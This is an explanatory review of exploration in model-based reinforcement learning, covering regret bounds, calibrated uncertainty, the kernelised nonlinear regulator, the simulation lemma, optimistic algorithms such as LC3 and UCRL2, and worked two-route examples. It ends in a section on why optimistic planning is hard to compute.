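# Exploration in model-based reinforcement learning: optimistic planning, reward bonuses, posterior sampling and randomised rewards

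## Exploring with a learned model of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the resulting state of the environment, and receives a numerical reward, whose total over time it tries to maximise. A model-based agent also learns a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It can use this model to try out plans in simulation, where a mistake wastes only computing time, so it tends to need fewer real interactions than an agent without a model. This matters most where interactions are slow or expensive, as they are with robots.

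The agent fits its model to transitions it has collected, so the model is accurate where the agent has been and unreliable elsewhere. An agent that always follows the best plan in its current model may avoid the places where the model is wrong and so never collect the data that would correct it. Exploration means choosing some actions for the information they provide as well as for their reward. It is difficult to do this without wasting many episodes.

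### Episodes, planning and regret

Most of the theory concerns the episodic problem, which Foster and Rakhlin (2023) set out in its standard form in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. An episode is one run of the task. It begins in a start state $s_1$ and lasts for $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At step $h$ the agent is in state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and collects a reward $r(s_h,a_h)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a random new state $s_{h+1}$, with probabilities $P(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)$, called the dynamics, that depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state and step, and its value $V^\pi$ is its average total reward per episode. Many papers assume that the agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the dynamics.

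*Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Randomized Reward* (Wang and Li, 2023) describes the usual loop. In episode $k$ the agent fits a dynamics model to all the transitions it has seen, plans a policy $\pi^k$ in the fitted model, runs that policy for one real episode and adds the new transitions to its data. For the planning step, theorists often assume a planning oracle, a procedure that returns the best policy for a given model and reward function. Dynamic programming does this for small finite problems by working backwards from the last step and picking, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. For a robot with continuous states the oracle is an idealisation, and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm or a short-range planner has to approximate it inside the model. Wang and Li note that planning takes computation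 but no real interactions.

The standard measure of how well an agent explores is its regret, the total reward it has lost over $K$ episodes compared with always following the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi^k}\bigr).$$

If an agent settles on a policy that is worse than the best one by a fixed amount, its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes $K$, as it would if the agent never learned. Good algorithms have regret that grows like $\sqrt K$, so their average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

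A worst-case, or frequentist, regret bound holds for every environment in an assumed class, while a Bayesian regret bound holds on average over environments drawn from a prior distribution that the agent knows. A worst-case bound implies a Bayesian one for any prior on the same class, but a Bayesian bound does not imply a worst-case one, because an algorithm can have very high regret in one environment in a thousand with little effect on the average. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, point out that the two measures can differ greatly only if the algorithm's regret varies greatly between environments. According to Foster and Rakhlin, under technical conditions, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can reach equals the lowest Bayesian regret under the hardest prior.

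### Uncertainty about the dynamics

A prediction of the next state can be uncertain because the environment is noisy, so that the same action in the same state leads to different results, or because the agent has too little data. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, use the common terms aleatoric uncertainty for the first and epistemic uncertainty for the second. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore, because more data can reduce it. After a thousand tosses of a coin, for example, the next toss is still unpredictable, but further tosses would teach the agent very little about the coin.

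To act on its epistemic uncertainty an agent needs a number for it, and the number has to be trustworthy. Write the true dynamics as $f(s,a)$ plus noise, and the fitted model as a mean prediction $\mu_k(s,a)$ with an uncertainty $u_k(s,a)$. Curi and colleagues call the model calibrated if, with high probability,

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_k(s,a)|\le \beta_k\,u_k(s,a)$$

for every state and action and in every episode at once, where $\beta_k$ is a known factor. Wang and Li use a version for whole distributions, in which the sum of absolute differences between the true and the fitted next-state probabilities is at most $\beta\,u_k(s,a)$. The heavy part of either definition is the word "every". It covers states the agent has never visited, and there the uncertainty simply has to be large.

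Gaussian processes give such a number directly. A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts the outcome at a new point as a weighted sum of the outcomes already observed. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, sets the weights. The uncertainty starts at a fixed level and falls as data accumulate at similar points. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) give the exact formulas in *SOMBRL* and rely on the fact that a Gaussian process is calibrated if the true dynamics are smooth enough in the sense of its kernel. Neural networks scale to larger problems, where the common approach is to train an ensemble of several networks from different random starts on the same data and use their disagreement as the uncertainty. Ensembles have no such proof of calibration, and Curi and colleagues state that neural networks are not calibrated in general, though recalibration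 after training can help. The networks may all make the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement would then understate the uncertainty.

### The kernelised nonlinear regulator

One family of dynamics comes up throughout this literature, because it is rich enough to be interesting and simple enough for exact formulas. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, named it the kernelised nonlinear regulator (KNR), building on earlier work by Mania, Jordan and Recht. The next state is

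$$s_{h+1}=W^*\phi(s_h,a_h)+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\phi$ is a known function that turns a state and action into a vector of features, $W^*$ is an unknown matrix, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. The features can be as nonlinear as one likes, even discontinuous. Only the matrix is left to learn, and that is an ordinary linear regression. The ridge estimate, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large entries, is

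$$W^k=\Bigl(\sum s_{h+1}\,\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Bigr)\Lambda_k^{-1},\qquad \Lambda_k=\lambda I+\sum\phi(s_h,a_h)\,\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top,$$

with both sums over all past transitions. The matrix $\Lambda_k$ records which directions in feature space the agent has covered, and the epistemic uncertainty at a state and action is the length of its feature vector as measured by the inverse of that matrix:

$$u_k(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

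In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Then $\Lambda_k$ is diagonal, its diagonal entries are the visit counts plus $\lambda$, and a pair with $n$ visits has uncertainty $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$. With overlapping features, a visit to one pair also lowers the uncertainty of similar ones. The model is also calibrated, meaning that with high probability the error $\|(W^*-W^k)\phi(s,a)\|$ is at most $\sqrt{\beta_k}\,u_k(s,a)$, where $\beta_k$ grows logarithmically if the features are finite in number and bounded.

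However, someone has to supply the features $\phi$. If no matrix $W^*$ fits the real dynamics with those features, the guarantees no longer hold. Kakade and colleagues leave learning good features to future work.

### Greedy planning on two routes

The following problem has one unknown number and is small enough that we can work out by hand what each exploration method does. In every episode the agent chooses between two routes. The safe route always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky route leads to one of two end states, "through", which gives a reward of 1, and "blocked", which gives 0. The agent knows these rewards, but it does not know that the risky route gets through with probability 0.7. So far it has tried the risky route ten times and got through four times.

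The best fit to these data is a success probability of 0.4. Greedy planning follows the best policy in the fitted model as if the model were correct, so here it picks the safe route, because 0.5 is greater than 0.4. The agent then gets no new data about the risky route, so its estimate stays at 0.4 and it takes the safe route in every later episode. It loses 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per episode, or 200 over a thousand episodes.

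How unlucky was this start? The chance of four or fewer successes in ten tries at a true rate of 0.7 is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{10}{j}\,0.7^{j}\,0.3^{10-j}\approx 0.047,$$

a little under one in twenty. Averaged over all possible starts, then, a greedy agent still loses at least 0.047 × 0.2, or nearly 0.01 per episode, and its expected regret grows in proportion to $K$. More initial tries help without curing the problem: with twenty, the chance of an estimate below one half falls to about 1.7 per cent. Foster and Rakhlin use an even starker case of the same shape, a sure 0.5 against a three-in-four chance of 1 with one try of each, where the greedy agent gets stuck with probability one quarter.

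Many practical systems use a more careful form of greedy planning, in which the agent maximises the expected return averaged over all the models it considers plausible, weighted by their posterior probability. Sukhija and colleagues list several well-known algorithms of this type. In the two-route example, four successes in ten tries give a posterior mean of 5/12, about 0.42, from a uniform prior, so the agent still stays on the safe route. Averaging discards the width of the posterior, which is what matters here. An agent with 400 successes in 1,000 tries would make the same choice and would almost certainly be right.

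The two agents differ in the standard error of their estimates, which can serve as $u_k$ here. It is about 0.155 after ten tries and about 0.0155 after a thousand. The true value is 0.3 above the estimate of 0.4. That is just under two standard errors for the agent with ten tries, so a factor $\beta_k$ of 2 covers it.

Greedy planning does have sublinear regret for linear dynamics with quadratic costs, a classic problem in control theory. But Curi and colleagues show that it can fail even at swinging up a pendulum.

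### From model error to value error

Nearly every regret proof in this area uses the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. The lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted value by the dynamics model's one-step errors along that policy's own trajectory.

The derivation takes a few lines. Fix a policy $\pi$. Let $V_h$ be its value from step $h$ onwards in the real environment, with dynamics $P$, and let $\hat V_h$ be the same quantity in the model, with dynamics $\hat P$. Write $PV(s,a)$ for the average of $V$ over the next state. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel on subtraction, and adding and subtracting $P\hat V_{h+1}$ gives

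$$\hat V_h-V_h=(\hat P-P)\hat V_{h+1}+P\,(\hat V_{h+1}-V_{h+1}).$$

The term with $\hat P-P$ is the model's error at the current step. The other is the same difference in value one step later, averaged over where the real environment actually goes. Apply the identity to that remainder, again and again, until the episode ends and nothing is left to differ. The result is

$$\hat V_1(s_1)-V_1(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat P-P)\hat V_{h+1}(s_h,a_h)\bigr],$$

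where the average is over real trajectories of $\pi$. Values lie between 0 and $H$, so each term is at most $H/2$ times the summed absolute difference between the fitted and the true next-state probabilities. With a model calibrated in Wang and Li's sense, the whole error is therefore at most $\tfrac12 H\beta\sum_h\mathbb E[u_k(s_h,a_h)]$. Foster and Rakhlin give the mirror image, with the average over trajectories in the model.

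Gaussian noise allows a sharper form. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021), adapting a lemma of Kakade and colleagues, bounds the error by

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{h}\min\bigl\{2\|f(s_h,a_h)-\hat f(s_h,a_h)\|^2/\sigma^2,\;1\bigr\}\Bigr]},$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction of the mean. The noise variance in the denominator looks odd at first. The reason is that two wide bell curves with slightly different centres overlap almost entirely, so the same error in the mean does less harm when the noise is large. With almost no noise the bound tells one nothing: every term reaches its cap of 1 and the total is $H^2$, more than any policy can earn. The original lemma of Kakade and colleagues also replaces the worst possible total cost with the average of its square, so it covers problems where costs have no upper limit.

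Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* how loose the lemma is for infinite-horizon problems in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a model that misplaces 5 per cent of the probability at each step, the standard bound on the value error is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Their exact bound is about 83. The standard bound is looser because it counts a new error at every step, even for probability that has already been misplaced and cannot be misplaced again. The two bounds are close when the model error is small, so the looseness matters little late in learning.

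For exploration, the important thing about the lemma is which trajectories it averages over. Split the loss in one episode into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi^k}=\bigl(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\bigr)+\bigl(\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^k}\bigr)+\bigl(\hat V^{\pi^k}-V^{\pi^k}\bigr).$$

For the two routes, this becomes 0.2 = 0.3 − 0.1 + 0. The middle term is never positive for a greedy agent, because $\pi^k$ is the best policy in the model. The last term is the model's error about the policy the agent actually runs. By the simulation lemma, it depends on the states the agent visits, so it shrinks as data from those states accumulate. For the safe route it is already zero. The problem is the first term, 0.3, which is the model's error about the optimal policy. That error lies along a path the agent does not take, so repeated fitting, planning and acting never reduce it.

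### Why random actions are a poor substitute

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the actions. In one version, $\varepsilon$-greedy, the agent follows its greedy plan with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks a random action. Sukhija and colleagues report that naive methods like this still dominate in real applications because they are simple. Foster and Rakhlin acknowledge that it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, or in which domains. Noise may well be enough when rewards lead the agent step by step towards the goal.

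On the two routes, $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration works, but slowly. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent tries the risky route at random in one episode out of twenty. At the true success rate, it needs a little over five more tries before its estimate passes 0.5, so it takes about a hundred episodes to switch to the risky route and loses about 19 in reward over that time. Afterwards it still takes the safe route at random in one episode out of twenty, which loses an average of 0.01 per episode. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks at the right rate, regret in one-step problems like this grows as $K^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt K$ for better methods.

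Undirected exploration does much worse over many steps. Foster and Rakhlin's example is a "combination lock", a chain of states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent along the chain, the other rules out any reward for that episode, and the only reward comes after $H$ correct choices in a row. Random actions succeed with probability $2^{-H}$, which for $H=20$ is about one in a million. A greedy planner with noise does little better. Even if it has learned the way to the fifth state, it has no reason to return there while its fitted model shows no route to the reward. An agent that explored on purpose would go to the last state it knew and try an untried action. If that action failed, the agent would know the other was correct, so for $H=20$ it would open the lock after at most twenty failed episodes.

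Kakade and colleagues found the same contrast in a small maze, using 50 episodes of 30 steps and four random seeds. An agent that acted at random never reached the goal, and neither did PETS, which plans with an ensemble of neural networks. An agent that sampled its models from a posterior reached the goal in every run, after 25 episodes on average. One maze and four seeds are thin evidence, and the 25-episode average is for the best of several settings, but the difference in success rates is large. PETS also estimated its uncertainty, but its planner averaged over it instead of using it to explore.

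## Optimistic planning and its regret bound

Greedy planning fails when the agent is wrong about a policy it never tries. One remedy is to plan with every model that the data allow instead of only the best fit. These models form the confidence set $\mathcal M_k$, which contains all the models that fit the data from before episode $k$ well enough. The margin is wide enough that the true model lies inside with high probability. Optimistic planning searches over policies and models together,

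$$(\pi^k,\tilde P^k)=\arg\max_{\pi,\;P\in\mathcal M_k}V_P^\pi,$$

where $V_P^\pi$ is the value that $\pi$ would have if the dynamics were $P$. The agent runs $\pi^k$ in the real environment, adds the transitions to its data and computes a new set. It has no further use for $\tilde P^k$, which served only to pick the policy. Kakade and colleagues point out that this joint maximisation is hard to compute in general, and they assume an oracle that performs it. That assumption is much stronger than a planning oracle, which handles one model at a time.

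### Optimism on two routes

In the two-route example, the agent needs an interval for the risky route's success probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency after $n$ independent tries is off by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this bound to 0.1 with $n=10$ gives $\epsilon\approx0.39$, so the 90 per cent interval around the observed 0.4 runs from 0.01 to 0.79. In the most favourable model the risky route is worth 0.79, more than the safe route's 0.5, so the agent takes the risky route.

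At the true rate of 0.7 this is the right choice, so the agent loses nothing. It would go back to the safe route only after a very bad run. The shortest such run is nine failures in a row, which has a probability of about one in 50,000.

Suppose instead that the true rate were 0.3. The agent has the same data, so it still takes the risky route and now loses 0.2 per episode. But each try also narrows the interval. If successes arrive at the true rate, the upper end drops below 0.5 after about 37 more tries, and the agent then leaves the risky route, having lost about 7.4 in all. An optimistic agent's mistakes produce the data that corrects them, whereas a greedy agent that wrongly stays on the safe route learns nothing more about the risky one.

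A fixed 90 per cent interval is too narrow for a long run. Over many episodes it will sometimes miss the true value, and if it falls entirely below that value even once, the agent can switch to the safe route permanently. The theory therefore uses intervals that hold in all episodes at once, which are somewhat wider.

### The confidence set for the KNR

In the KNR a model is a matrix $W$, and Kakade and colleagues use the set

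$$\mathcal M_k=\bigl\{W:\ \|(W-W^k)\Lambda_k^{1/2}\|^2\le\beta_k\bigr\},$$

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. This is an ellipsoid centred on the ridge estimate $W^k$. It is narrow in the feature directions that the data cover well and long in the others. Inserting $\Lambda_k^{1/2}\Lambda_k^{-1/2}$ between the matrix and the features shows that every $W$ in the set satisfies $\|(W-W^k)\phi(s,a)\|\le\sqrt{\beta_k}\,u_k(s,a)$. If the true matrix $W^*$ is in the set, the model is therefore calibrated.

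How large does $\beta_k$ have to be? Substituting the true dynamics into the formula for the ridge estimate gives its error exactly:

$$W^k-W^*=-\lambda W^*\Lambda_k^{-1}+\sum\epsilon_h\,\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_k^{-1}.$$

The term with $\lambda$ comes from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero and does more harm when $W^*$ is large. The sum is the noise that has accumulated in the data. Bounding both gives, up to constant factors,

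$$\beta_k\approx\lambda\|W^*\|^2+\sigma^2\Bigl(d_s+\log k+\log\frac{\det\Lambda_k}{\det(\lambda I)}\Bigr),$$

where $d_s$ is the number of coordinates of the state. The determinant of $\Lambda_k$ measures how much of the feature space the agent has covered. It appears because the agent chooses its own data. Past noise influences where the agent goes next, which breaks the usual confidence intervals for regression, and the log-determinant is the price of intervals that survive this. The $\log k$ comes from spreading the risk of failure over time. The proof allows episode $k$ a failure probability of $3/(\pi^2k^2)$, and these add up to one half over all episodes. On average, then, the truth lies outside the set in at most half an episode, however long the agent runs.

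### From optimism to a regret bound

Suppose that the truth does lie in the set. Then the optimal policy paired with the true model is one of the candidates in the maximisation, and its value is $V^{\pi^*}$. The pair that the agent chooses has the highest value of all candidates, so its predicted value $\tilde V^k$ is at least $V^{\pi^*}$. Hence

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\pi^k}\le\tilde V^k-V^{\pi^k}.$$

The loss in an episode is at most the amount by which the agent overestimated the value of the policy it ran. This bound does not depend on the model's error about the optimal policy, which is the error that kept the greedy agent on the safe route. In the two-route example, the overestimate is 0.79 − 0.7 = 0.09 and the real loss is zero. If the true rate were 0.3, the overestimate would be 0.49 and the real loss 0.2. Proofs still start from this inequality. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning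 with Smooth Kernels* (2026), for example, uses it and then divides the overestimate into chance variation in the rewards, chance variation in the transitions, and the amount by which each planned value exceeds a one-step lookahead in the real environment.

The simulation lemma bounds the overestimate by the chosen model's one-step errors along the states that $\pi^k$ really visits. The chosen matrix and the true matrix both lie in the ellipsoid, so each is within $\sqrt{\beta_k}\,u_k$ of the ridge estimate and they differ by at most $2\sqrt{\beta_k}\,u_k$. With the Gaussian form of the lemma, Kakade and colleagues bound the loss in episode $k$ by

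$$\sqrt{HV_{\max}\Bigl(\frac{4\beta_k}{\sigma^2}+H\Bigr)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\Bigl[\min\Bigl\{\sum_{h}u_k(s_h,a_h)^2,\,1\Bigr\}\Bigr]},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest average squared total cost of any policy. (They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the signs.) A large loss thus requires a visit to uncertain states, and the visit itself supplies data about them.

It remains to show that the agent cannot keep finding new uncertain states for long. The elliptical potential lemma does this:

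$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\Bigl\{\sum_hu_k(s_h,a_h)^2,\,1\Bigr\}\le2\log\frac{\det\Lambda_{K+1}}{\det(\lambda I)}.$$

In the proof, the data from one episode multiply $\det\Lambda_k$ by at least $1+\sum_hu_k^2$, so $\log\det\Lambda_k$ rises by at least $\log(1+\sum_hu_k^2)$. Since $x\le 2\log(1+x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, if $\sum_hu_k^2$ is at most 1, it is at most twice the rise in $\log\det\Lambda_k$. Summed over the episodes, these rises telescope to the logarithm of the ratio of the last determinant to the first. With $d_\phi$ features and feature vectors of length at most $B$, this logarithm is at most $d_\phi\log(1+KHB^2/(d_\phi\lambda))$.

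For a single state-action pair with its own feature and $\lambda=1$, the squared uncertainty before each visit is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These squares add up to 7.5 after a thousand visits and 9.8 after ten thousand. The uncertainties themselves add up to 62 and 199, growing roughly as the square root of the number of visits. In the general proof, the $\sqrt K$ in the regret comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the sum of uncertainties $u_1,\dots,u_K$ by $\sqrt{K\sum_{k=1}^K u_k^2}$.

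The lemma is much older than its use here. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma for General Distributions* (2021) traces it to work by Lai and colleagues and describes it as a way to quantify how a linear model's uncertainty falls as observations arrive. The version in *Provably Efficient UCB-type Algorithms For Learning Predictive State Representations* (2023) replaces the number of features with the number of independent directions that the feature vectors span, which can be far smaller. The bound's growth with time is nearly tight. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) cites a one-dimensional construction in which the sum of uncertainties over $T$ steps reaches the order of $\sqrt{T\log T}$, the same as the upper bound.

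### The bound of LC3

Kakade and colleagues call the resulting algorithm LC3, for Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control. "Lower" refers to costs, since an optimist about costs expects them to be low. Its expected regret satisfies

$$\mathbb E[R(K)]\le C\sqrt{\gamma_K\,(\gamma_K+d_s+\log K+H)}\;\sqrt{V_{\max}HK},$$

with a constant $C$ of at most 20. The quantity $\gamma_K$ is the maximum information gain, the largest average value that $\log(\det\Lambda_{K+1}/\det(\lambda I))$ can reach under any way of choosing policies. It measures how much there is to learn about $W^*$ in $K$ episodes. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) states the elliptical potential lemma directly in terms of it. The number of features does not appear in the bound, so it can be infinite as long as the information gain grows slowly.

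If the $d_\phi$ features are bounded, per-step costs lie between 0 and 1, and $d_\phi+d_s$ is at least $H$, the bound becomes $\sqrt{d_\phi(d_\phi+d_s)H^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors. Two of the three factors of $H$ come from the size of the total cost and the third from the simulation lemma. Kakade and colleagues conjecture that $H^3$ can be reduced to $H^2$ under stronger assumptions.

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ enters the regret bound only through a logarithm. By the simulation lemma, a smaller variance makes every model error more harmful, but it also makes the regression more accurate. The factor $\sigma^2$ in $\beta_k$ cancels the one in the denominator.

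The bound has the right form, but its size is a poor guide to performance in practice. For a problem with the dimensions of the maze in Kakade and colleagues' experiments (100 features, two state coordinates and 30 steps) and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound stays above the trivial value $HK$ until about 300,000 episodes, even with the constant and all logarithms dropped. In the maze itself, the agent that sampled its models needed 25 episodes.

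At least some of the dependence on the horizon is an artefact of the analysis. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, study an optimistic planner for a general class $\mathcal P$ of models, with a confidence set built around the model that makes the data most likely. They assume that the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1 and that the dynamics are the same at every step. Their regret bound is of order

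$$\sqrt{d\,L\,\textstyle\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^k}}+d\,L,\qquad L=\log\frac{KH|\mathcal P|}{\delta},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^k}$ is the variance of the total reward under $\pi^k$, $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and $d$ is the Eluder dimension. That is, roughly, the length of the longest sequence of situations in which models that agree on all the earlier ones can still disagree about the next. The horizon appears only inside a logarithm, whereas LC3's bound, rescaled to the same total reward, still grows at least like $\sqrt H$. The improvement comes from comparing the average returns of two models through the variance of the return, where the standard proof uses its full range. If the true transitions are deterministic, the variance term drops out and regret grows only logarithmically with $K$.

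### The tabular origin: UCRL2

The argument took its standard form in problems with finitely many states and actions. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) consider a single run of $T$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and measure regret against the best long-run average reward. Because there are no resets to limit how long a mistake can last, they measure this with the diameter $D$. This is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, maximised over all pairs of states.

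Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps visit counts $N(s,a)$ and admits every environment whose rewards are close to the observed averages and whose transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by a total of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\log(2At/\delta)}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}$$

at step $t$. It follows the optimistic policy until the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, and only then plans again. With probability at least $1-\delta$ its regret is at most $34\,DS\sqrt{AT\log(T/\delta)}$.

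The proof has the same structure as LC3's. The diameter $D$ replaces the horizon because the planned values of two states can differ by at most $D$. This bound holds because the set contains the real environment, so the optimistic plan could always travel from the worse state to the better one in about $D$ steps. A counting argument replaces the elliptical potential lemma and shows that the sum of $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ along the agent's path is at most $(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{SAT}$.

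Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there is an environment where its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. UCRL2's upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) closed this gap up to logarithms with UCRL-V, which sets the width of its confidence intervals from the observed variance. The gap therefore came from the width of UCRL2's confidence set and the way the proof accounted for it, not from optimism itself.

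### A set that is too wide

UCRL2's loose confidence set can increase regret in the two-route example. With three states, two actions, $\delta=0.1$ and $t$ equal to the number of tries, its formula allows a difference of about 5 after ten tries, although two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 in total. The set therefore includes every distribution, even one in which the risky route always succeeds. This does no harm if the true success rate is 0.7, but if it is 0.3, the upper end drops below 0.5 only after about 3,100 tries, compared with 47 for the Hoeffding interval. Over a thousand episodes, the agent then loses 200, the same amount that the greedy agent lost by never trying the risky route.

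Some of the extra width is needed because UCRL2's set has to hold throughout a run of any length, while the 90 per cent interval holds at only one moment, but much of it is avoidable. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents UCRL3, which bounds each transition probability separately and accounts for how many next states are possible. UCRL3 has a smaller regret bound than UCRL2, and it had clearly lower regret than earlier variants of UCRL2 in experiments on standard environments.

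A wider confidence set makes the regret bound larger, roughly in proportion to the set's width, but never invalidates it. With few episodes, a valid bound can still be too large to be useful.

### A radius nobody knows

The radius $\beta_k$ depends on the noise level $\sigma$ and on the size of $W^*$, the matrix the agent is trying to learn. LC3 also needs both values to set $\lambda=\sigma^2/\|W^*\|^2$. In practice, someone has to supply upper bounds on them. Overestimating $\|W^*\|$ loosens the regret bound slightly, because the information gain grows only logarithmically as $\lambda$ falls. Overestimating $\sigma$ by a factor of two roughly doubles the regret bound. Underestimating either is worse, because $W^*$ may then lie outside the confidence set and the guarantee no longer applies.

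How much this matters depends on the problem. If the agent on the two routes used half the Hoeffding width, its interval would end at 0.59 and exclude the true rate of 0.7, but it would still choose the risky route because 0.59 exceeds 0.5. With a quarter of the width, the interval would end just below 0.5 and the agent would behave exactly like the greedy one. The proof assumes that the true model is in the set, but the optimism step only needs the set to contain a model under which some policy is worth at least as much as the true optimum. The agent can sometimes choose well even without such a model.

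### A model class that omits the truth

Both proofs bound the regret from episodes in which the confidence set excludes the true model. Kakade and colleagues count up to $\sqrt{V_{\max}}$ of regret for LC3 in each such episode. The expected number of these episodes is at most one half, so they add at most $\sqrt{V_{\max}}/2$ to the expected regret. Jaksch and colleagues count the full reward of every step in such episodes as regret for UCRL2, and show that the total stays below $\sqrt T$ with high probability. Neither result holds if the model class does not contain the true model, because the confidence set then fails in every episode and this part of the regret bound grows in proportion to $K$.

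Suppose the agent on the two routes had a model class in which the risky route succeeds at most 45 per cent of the time. Even its most optimistic model gives that route a 0.45 chance of success, so the agent never leaves the safe route, as the greedy agent doesn't. The failure is harder to notice in the KNR. If the features are wrong, the ellipsoid keeps shrinking around the matrix that fits best, and the agent becomes more certain of a wrong model.

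Kakade and colleagues encountered this problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground. Adding more random features did not significantly reduce their model's error.

The obvious defence is to use a larger model class. The number of models appears only in a logarithm in the bound of Wang and colleagues, so a class a million times larger adds about 14 to that logarithm. But a richer class can have a higher Eluder dimension, which multiplies the bound. The agent then has more possibilities to rule out by trying them.

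### Exploring what the task does not need

One worry about optimism is that it sends the agent to every place it knows little about, whether or not the task requires it. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson, 2023) gives an example that seems to support this. The state is a single number, and the dynamics change sharply near ten points. The task is to hold the state at one of these points, so the other nine are irrelevant. An agent that tries to learn all the parameters equally well spends most of its effort on the irrelevant ones and fails to find a good controller. An agent that uses random inputs also fails, because it almost never reaches the point that matters. The paper's method, which concentrates on the parameters that most affect the final controller, succeeds. In simulations of a drone and a car, it needed about half as many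 episodes as the alternatives.

None of the agents in the comparison is optimistic, so the example shows only the drawbacks of uniform and random exploration. The paper instead uses LC3 as a subroutine that its method calls to collect the data it chooses. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that LC3's regret bound, converted into a guarantee for a final controller, is looser than their own guarantee. Their goal is also different, because the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and is judged only on the cost of the controller it produces at the end.

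Optimistic planning visits an uncertain state only if some model in the confidence set makes the trip worthwhile. In the ten-point example, each step away from the target reduces the total reward, so an optimistic agent would seek out another point only if a plausible model offered a better route to the target from there. A wide confidence set contains many such models. The steps that optimistic planning wastes are therefore spent testing possibilities that would increase the reward if they were true, such as the 37 extra tries of a risky route that succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

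An optimistic agent can also explore too little. Suppose that, besides the two routes, it has a third action that gives a sure 0.45 and reveals the risky route's success probability. If that probability is 0.3, taking the action once adds 0.05 to the regret and shows that the safe route is better. The optimistic agent never takes it, because the safe route gives more in every model. It learns by trying the risky route instead, which adds about 7.4 to the regret.

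## Why optimistic planning is hard to compute

Optimistic planning requires a joint search over policies and models, which can be hard for three separate reasons. Planning may be hard even in a single model that the agent knows exactly. Given an oracle that plans in any single model, the search over the confidence set could still be hard. And in some tasks no fast algorithm, optimistic or not, can find a good policy.

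In *Exponential Family Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Score Matching*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) use ridge regression to quickly fit a broad family of models that includes the kernelised nonlinear regulator (KNR), but they assume an oracle for optimistic planning. They note that optimistic planning is NP-hard in the worst case, even for an agent with an ordinary planning oracle.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most theorists believe that none exists. Every hardness result below depends on this conjecture, called P ≠ NP, or on a stronger one.

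### Planning in one known model

The running time of dynamic programming grows with the number of states. If a robot's state has ten coordinates and the planner allows 20 values for each, there are about $10^{13}$ states. Practical planners avoid enumerating them all. Model predictive control, which Li and colleagues suggest as an approximation, searches for a good short sequence of actions from the current state, carries out the first action and then searches again. It can miss a reward that takes more steps to reach than it plans ahead.

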